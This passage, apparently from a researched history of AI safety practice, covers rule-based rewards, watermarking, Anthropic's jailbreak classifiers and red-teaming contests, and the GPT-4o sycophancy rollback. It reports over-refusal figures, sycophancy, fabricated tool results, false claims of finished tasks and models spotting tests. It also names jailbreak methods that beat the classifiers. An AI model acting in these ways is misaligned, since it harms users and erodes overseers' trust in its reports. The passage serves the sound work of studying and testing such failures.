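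The team then broke the policy into propositions, simple statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Language models judged these more accurately than they could rate an answer against a long policy. For each proposition, a grader model estimates the probability that it is true. The total reward is

*R*(*p*, *c*) = *r*(*p*, *c*) + *w*₁φ₁(*p*, *c*) + *w*₂φ₂(*p*, *c*) + …

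where *p* is the prompt, *c* the answer and *r* the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability of one proposition, and each *w* is a weight that makes this number count for or against the answer.

Suppose a user asks for a slogan insulting immigrants. The policy requires a refusal, so a plain refusal should rank highest, a refusal that scolds the user next, and the slogan last. This simplified example uses invented weights: +1 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −3 for complying.

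| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.35 |
| The slogan | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −1.98 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the slogan higher, but the rules reverse the order. If the user had asked whether an existing slogan was hateful, the policy would call for compliance, and a helpful answer would rank above a refusal.

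To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised

loss = average of max(0, 1 + *R*(worse answer) − *R*(better answer))

over all pairs in which the policy ranked one answer above the other. The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point, as it does for every pair in the table. The real system had around 20 numbers from the grader for each type of response, few enough to fit the weights on a laptop in minutes.

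The researchers still had to label 518 answers by hand to check the grader and refine its instructions. On these examples, the largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, so the method needs a capable model. But the grader runs only during training, so it doesn't delay users' answers.

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained one model on helpfulness data alone and another on helpfulness data plus human safety labels. To create those labels, annotators familiar with the policy rated four answers to each safety prompt. Members of the research team then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

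| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal but let through more disallowed content than the human labels did. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 prompts that a moderation model had marked as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model trained with rules gave unsafe answers to about 4.0% of these and the one trained on human labels to 0.2%. Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into an F1 score, which weights the two equally, and reported 97.1 for the rules against 91.7 for the human labels. The higher score favours rule-based rewards for a general chatbot, where most requests are harmless, but a company would probably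 accept the extra refusals to avoid giving out weapons instructions.

The automated results also deserve some caution because they relied on the same kinds of propositions the team had used in training. Testing on XSTest alone would have missed much of the model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. The model trained on human labels answered 95.5% of the XSTest questions in the study but only 84.4% of OpenAI's own harmless prompts.

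Rules are easier to update than labels because, when a policy changes, the team can rewrite a proposition and refit the weights instead of sending thousands of answers back to annotators. But Mu and colleagues assumed that someone had already decided which requests should get which response.

### The Gemini image pause

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could generate images of people. Three weeks later, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explained why Google had switched that ability off. This is the company's own account, written by Prabhakar Raghavan, who was a senior vice president at Google.

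Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so a request for football players or someone walking a dog was meant to produce people of various ethnicities. This responded to a real fairness problem, similar to the one the search team in Holstein's study faced with pictures of CEOs.

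Raghavan described two failures. First, the adjustment also applied where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as in historical scenes or when the user had specified who should appear. His example was a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog". Second, the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts entirely because it treated them as sensitive.

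A test built like XSTest might have caught both failures before launch. It would pair each general request, such as one for a person walking a dog, with one that specifies an ethnicity or a historical setting, and a reviewer would check that the adjustment affected only the general one. Raghavan didn't say what Google had tested or how many requests went wrong, so we can't tell whether the company lacked such a test or ignored its results. His remark that the caution grew "over time" suggests a single check early in development would not have been enough.

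Google could apply the pause quickly because it rolled back only one of the chatbot's capabilities, but users could no longer generate even harmless pictures of people. Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before Google switched the capability back on. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further in a note to staff, promising structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and more robust evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (Michigan Public, 2024).

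### How SynthID-Text marks an answer

A watermark places a different burden on users than a refusal does. It leaves a pattern in the text that software can use to identify the text as the output of a particular AI system, but it doesn't block anything. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced such a method for text in May. Dathathri, See and colleagues published the details in *Nature* that October, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

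A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then samples one at random. SynthID-Text changes only this sampling step. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. For each round, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every possible token. The candidate with the higher value wins each pairing, and ties are broken at random.

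Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "wet" 20%. Four draws produce "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet".

| Word | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast". The other "grey" ties with "wet", and "wet" wins the coin toss. In the final, "wet" beats "grey" and becomes the next word. Anyone with the key can later recompute these scores from the text, without running the language model, and find that "wet" scored 1 in both rounds. A single word isn't enough to identify a watermark, but the average score over a long passage should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

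How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. If the two words in a first-round pairing differ, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four. If they are the same word, the tournament can't favour either, and the chance stays at one half. With *s* as the probability that two draws give the same word, the expected first-round value is

0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − *s*)

In the weather example, *s* is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the expected value is about 0.66. If the model assigns 99% probability to one word, the expected value is only about 0.505. Over 200 tokens, chance alone typically shifts the average by about 0.035, so the watermark would stand out in the first case but not the second. Real tournaments have more rounds, which gives more evidence per token, but short answers, exact facts and computer code remain hard to mark.

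The tournament need not make the writing worse, because the key is equally likely to favour either word in a pairing. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. SynthID-Text also has a "distorting" mode, which gives up some quality for a stronger watermark.

Google DeepMind tested the non-distorting mode in the Gemini chatbot by serving a watermarked model to part of the traffic and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The comparison covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia. Neither rating differed by a statistically significant amount between the watermarked and unwatermarked models. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are strong evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably harm the answers, but they don't show whether people mind having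 a watermark in text they may want to present as their own.

### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a text watermark too. Willison (2024), citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, wrote that the company had evidently had working prototypes for a couple of years without releasing one. OpenAI now says its earlier tests in ChatGPT showed no change in thumbs-down ratings or other product measures, so text quality was apparently not the obstacle.

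Surveys suggested that a watermark could also drive users away. In an April 2023 survey commissioned by OpenAI, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT's own users, whose text would be marked, were more worried. Tom's Hardware reported that 69% of them expected such a tool to lead to false accusations of cheating, and according to Search Engine Journal, almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. Some might not have followed through, but even a fraction of that loss would matter to a company.

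OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). Its watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes, but a determined person could easily remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI as a writing aid because English isn't their first language, a concern that would apply even if the detector never made a mistake. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong results if people checked enough text. OpenAI said it had prioritised marking images, audio and video because it judged them riskier, and that it was still considering the text watermark.

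Some of these objections also apply to Google's method, because rewriting every word removes any watermark of this type. Dathathri and colleagues argued that watermarking could help to limit accidental as well as deliberate misuse, and a mark that is easy to remove still identifies text from people who don't try to hide it. Google's decision makes sense if the aim is to label a large share of AI text with little effort, while OpenAI's makes sense if teachers and employers will treat the result as proof against an individual. OpenAI already knew that detection could be unreliable. In 2023 it had released a tool that tried to recognise AI text without a watermark, then withdrawn it after seven months because it missed too much AI text and wrongly flagged human writing.

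### The EU's marking duty

European law has since changed the decision for both companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make generated text identifiable by software. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 and that systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* describes a voluntary code that explains how companies can meet the requirement.

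Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic is applying it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a narrower plan, which watermarks ChatGPT text only in the EU but lets businesses anywhere turn on the watermark for text they generate through the API. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, for text, although it had adopted Google's SynthID for images and audio earlier in 2026.

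The old objections still apply. In OpenAI's tests, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it recognised 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. The company later strengthened the watermark in languages where it was harder to detect. If a university checked 10,000 Romanian essays by students and 1,000 by ChatGPT at the original rates, the detector would flag 100 of the students' essays and 422 of ChatGPT's, so about one accusation in five would be false.

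OpenAI currently limits access to its text detector to approved research and academic institutions studying how well the technology works. Anthropic offers watermark detection only to eligible organisations in a private preview. The code of practice exempts code snippets and outputs shorter than 200 tokens, where a watermark would rarely be detectable. The law may have weakened OpenAI's commercial reason for waiting, because EU users who dislike watermarks can no longer expect to avoid them by switching to another major provider.

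## A jailbreak classifier becomes a condition of launch (2025)

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its own policy required stronger protection against misuse unless the company could show that the model was well below a danger threshold.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published the research behind these classifiers in January, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly every harmful question in a field in useful detail. Someone without expertise could rely on such a jailbreak throughout a long project. In the team's automated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of attacks when it had refusal training but no classifiers.

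### How the classifiers work

The method starts with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with buying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and it allows school chemistry and explanations of how soap works. The list also allows harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to detect only chemical weapons content.

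A version of Claude without refusal training then writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Language models paraphrase and translate these texts, and the team adds disguises taken from known jailbreaks, so the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Contractors supply more harmless queries. OpenAI had trained its moderation service on live traffic, but with this method the team can edit the list of categories and generate new data to cover a new danger before any customer has asked about it.

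The input classifier is a language model that checks everything sent to the guarded model for harmful content. It also blocks attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier.

The output classifier gives a score *s* after every token, estimating the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops. Training minimises

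loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions *t* of error(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. The second term rewards the classifier for recognising early where an answer is heading. The first keeps it practising ordinary text prediction, much as the γ term did for InstructGPT.

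A product can't take back its decision to stop an answer. If the scores for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, the user loses the answer at the second token, however low the later scores are. Training therefore moves gradually from the current score to the highest score so far:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token.

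Sharma and colleagues found that the design they used for the input classifier was more accurate for outputs too, but they kept the token-by-token version because it made streaming simpler. In a check on 10,000 attacks, that version stopped the answer too late to keep harmful information from the user in 1.17% of cases.

### The prototype

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A universal jailbreak would earn a tester up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval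 of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually cites "more than 3,000".

None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports. One apparent success came from a software error. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but the system then sent the tester up to 128 more tokens.

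The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a shipped product, and it makes the good result harder to interpret, because a filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary conversations will probably also stop many attacks that a usable filter would miss.

### The revised version

| | Prototype | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
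| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller |
| Main test | 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | 10,000 automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

The team reduced false positives mainly by describing harmless content better. It greatly expanded the list of allowed subjects and, in early experiments, added subjects that a previous classifier had wrongly blocked. Training on the longer list also improved detection of attacks by more than 40%, with false positives held to the same limits. The team used more training data and disguised it in more ways, but dropped examples from automated attacks because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories.

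The new classifiers started from a version of Haiku without safety training, because a model already trained to refuse applies a broader definition of harm and may, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous. The team then set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most five percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, the over-refusal test from 2024.

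Some of the improvement came from covering less of the prototype's CBRN list. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full list, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the published 0.38%. The 1.74% rate is the fairer comparison with the prototype's 44%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, noted that the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise amounts to 19 conversations. Classifiers can only add refusals, so the true increase is presumably above zero. A margin of error wide enough to include zero also includes 0.76 points, twice the measured rise.

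The increase was larger for people who ask about chemistry. On 1,000 real chemistry queries, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, but 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers cost more to run but made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

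The revised version needed an estimated 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model, based on API prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so the classifiers used most of their compute to process inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) described a successor that needed less compute.

### A week of public attacks

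Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025, to gather far more attacks than a canary release would include. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer was good enough for them to move on to the next question.

13,960 people tried the demonstration. Anthropic based its results on the 339 who passed at least one question. Together, they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and considered another's attack borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer. The successful methods included encoded text, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless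 ones. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later estimated that each winner had spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The classifiers had made an attack laborious but not impossible. Anthropic argued that a real attacker would have a harder time, because nobody would grade the answers and the company could update the classifiers during the attack. But a real attacker could also take longer than a week and would need only one success, which they could then share.

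The grader, a version of Claude, also over-refused. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. In most of these cases, participants ran the grader again.

### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, commits the company not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it reaches this threshold or if Anthropic hasn't yet shown that it is far enough below it.

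Claude Opus 4 was the first model to launch under this standard. It did better than its predecessor on tasks such as planning how to acquire a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID with Claude Opus 4's help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the decision to apply the standard precautionary, because the company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed. According to the models' system card, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the previous standard.

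ASL-3 also covers the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For misuse by customers, it requires Anthropic to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic has to meet seven criteria:

- map the likely threats
- build several layers of defence
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help
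- fix jailbreaks promptly
- define in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and monitor it
- set rules for giving trusted users fewer restrictions
- apply the same protections when another company hosts the model

None of these criteria mentions classifiers or sets a maximum jailbreak rate. Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and argued that nobody has the real-world statistics to justify a precise target. Anthropic, which wanted to launch, therefore relied on its own judgement to decide whether it had met the standard.

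### Why the scope was so narrow

The safeguards targeted CBRN weapons because the policy's threshold concerned those weapons. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed made up "the vast majority of the risk", according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

Anthropic also concentrated on long projects. The experts it consulted expected weapons work to take weeks or months and to need dozens of answers from the model, so the safeguards did not aim to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues illustrated why imperfect blocking could still help. Suppose an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance of completing each step. With classifiers, the attacker gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help, which gives a 50% chance, on the rest. The average chance per step is then

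0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If the chance of success at each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about two in a million. For a five-step project, it falls from 77% to 27%. The huge reduction depends on the project being long and on every step having to work independently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that real novices could recover from some errors by asking again. Anthropic also accepted that its protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

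### Evidence for the version that shipped

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 were smaller than the ones that people had attacked for thousands of hours, and aimed for a lower false positive rate. They covered biology, whereas the public demonstration had been about chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust, and ran new tests on the candidates for release. The candidates blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks collected from earlier testers, compared with 93.1% for the prototype, though testers had designed those attacks for an older system. New red-teaming, including a bug bounty, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, and Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them.

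Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak gave novices real help. It asked 24 people who had scientific training, but none in biology, to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The result suggests that getting past the classifiers made the model's answers much less useful. But the trial had only eight people per group and tested a single jailbreak, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned against applying the result to all jailbreaks.

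### Exemptions and updates

Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checked each applicant's legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It then monitored how exempt organisations used the model and could turn the classifiers back on. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had an established relationship with, so a student or a small new laboratory would presumably have found it harder to qualify.

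To learn about new jailbreaks, Anthropic paid $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal ones, hired firms to watch forums and black markets, and ran slower, more accurate classifiers on past conversations. When it finds a jailbreak, it can train the classifiers on many variations written by a language model. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's testers, training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one or two hours, but deploying the new classifier could take days.

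The quick fix raised false positives on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology could reverse the increase, but a company fixing a dangerous jailbreak has reason to release the update before preparing them.

Even with fast updates, Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on up to 10–20% of days. The company considered this acceptable because a weapons project would need help for much longer.

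### Objections and replies

The narrow scope drew criticism because the classifiers did nothing about other serious misuse. Anthropic defended it partly on practical grounds, arguing that a narrow filter blocks fewer harmless users and so gives fewer people a reason to look for ways around it. The company also kept its other protections, including refusal training, for other kinds of harm.

Biologists had stronger grounds for complaint. As evidence of good coverage, Anthropic reported that its classifiers blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work. The test excludes clearly hazardous information by design, so a virologist could read the same figure as a measure of over-refusal. Anthropic responded with exemptions and further tuning. According to CyberScoop, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that false positives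 had fallen by half since Opus 4 and tenfold since it first described them. These ratios came without the underlying rates, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the filter still blocked legitimate work. Chat users could continue a blocked conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. In 2026, Anthropic introduced broader biology blocks, which it described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

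Anthropic also ran most of the tests behind its decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* questioned whether the company's evaluations supported activating ASL-3. Anthropic held that being unable to rule out the danger was enough reason to activate it. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but it means the launch doesn't establish that Opus 4 could have helped anyone build a weapon. The UK's AI Safety Institute and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, helped test the safeguards by attacking early prototypes. But Anthropic chose the questions and pass marks for the main tests, and it published its assessment only in redacted form.

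*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that policies like Anthropic's are voluntary in the United States. A company can therefore change its own conditions for launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard for preventing theft of model weights no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, and it didn't affect the classifiers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in 2026, Anthropic defended the policy's record by saying that the need to comply with ASL-3 had led it to develop more accurate classifiers.

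## Testing whether a model update is fit to release (2025–2026)

ASL-3 set conditions for launching a new model that might help someone build a weapon. Companies also change models that people already use, and in early 2025 a change to a chatbot's personality had to meet much looser conditions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

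OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a Bloomberg example cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even an uncommon fault could affect many people.

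### What changed in training

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, as it had InstructGPT, but combined rewards from several sources. The rewards reflected whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

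For example, suppose the existing rewards score a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and two new changes each favour flattery by 0.3 points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2 points. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, so training makes it more likely. A team that tests each change separately would miss this problem, so it also has to test the combined model.

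### The tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users, not people who want reassurance about a bad plan. The company used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches.

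None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Ethics staff had described a similar gap between research and product to Ali and colleagues, but in this case the company had already written down the behaviour it wanted.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before launch, which it called "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. An A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of these favourable results, despite the staff's vague warning, and later said this was "the wrong call".

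OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. Like Meta's removal of the Llama 2 prompt, this required no retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty version for three to four days.

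### Why user approval missed the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI had also trained the updated model on thumbs ratings. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on a test that counts ratings even if its answers haven't improved, so the A/B tests were a weak check on this update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators so that answers look preferable without being better.

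The timing of ratings adds to the problem because people usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it by, for example, quitting a job or sending an angry message. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when people come to regret advice, but a person may stay satisfied for months while the chatbot keeps confirming their false belief.

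Even when users notice the harm at once, average approval can hide it. Suppose flattery raises approval from 70% to 72% in 99 of every 100 conversations, and lowers it from 70% to 40% in the one where the user needed to hear an objection. Overall approval still rises to about 71.7%.

A/B tests can still be useful for safety, because a large enough test gives good evidence about whatever it measures. Google DeepMind used thumbs ratings sensibly when it tested its text watermark, because it wanted to know whether users would notice worse answers and had not trained the watermark to win ratings. To test for sycophancy, OpenAI could have had a grader label each answer in both groups as sycophantic or not, then compared the rates.

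That comparison needs many answers to detect a change in rare faults. If an update raises the rate of a fault from 10 to 20 per 100,000 answers, a company needs about 235,000 labelled answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. By then, users have already received the faulty answers.

### New launch gates

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let interested users test some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes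 to be minor.

The commitment to expert judgement addresses the decision that went wrong, but it leaves open how worried the experts must be to block a release. "Slightly off" could describe many harmless changes in tone, and a company that blocked every update over such a comment would release very few. The team needs to know what the fault is and how often users would encounter it, preferably before release.

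### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to estimate this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose a company wants to replace an old model with a new candidate. It takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, it deletes the old model's reply and everything after it, and the candidate writes a new reply. If someone spent three messages describing a business idea and then asked whether to quit their job, the candidate would see the whole exchange up to that question before answering.

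An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking, and the team adds any important ones to its list. For each fault on the list, the team writes instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply has the fault. The team then freezes these instructions so that it can't change the measure after seeing the results. The forecast is simply

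predicted rate = simulated replies with the fault / all simulated replies

The company can use these rates when it decides whether to release the model. If it goes ahead, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with its forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 faults. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and the grader could read the model's written reasoning to detect them.

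The team compared its forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which contains real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other used each fault's rate in the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

The team simulated the earlier releases in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 study attempted prediction. It publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any member looked at the results. The main figures use the later forecasts, which came too late to inform the launch.

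### What the forecasts got right

For faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. These are small samples, pooled over three model changes, and they cover only the kinds of forbidden content that both methods could test. Across all 20 faults, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes at least that large.

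Some of the gap comes from one category, extremism. None of the four models produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict the direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 of 10. The extremism cases still count in the simulation's favour because it detected changes where the difficult prompts showed none.

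The predicted rates were often close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 or about 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the true number was 10. The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation, probably including one that assumes the rates haven't changed.

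Replaying real conversations also reduces the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. When GPT-5.2 had to classify conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test material as tests, apparently because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

### What they got wrong

Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming nothing would change (*p* = 0.66). The table shows the number of cases per 100,000 replies for three faults that the simulation predicted well and three that it predicted badly.

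| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
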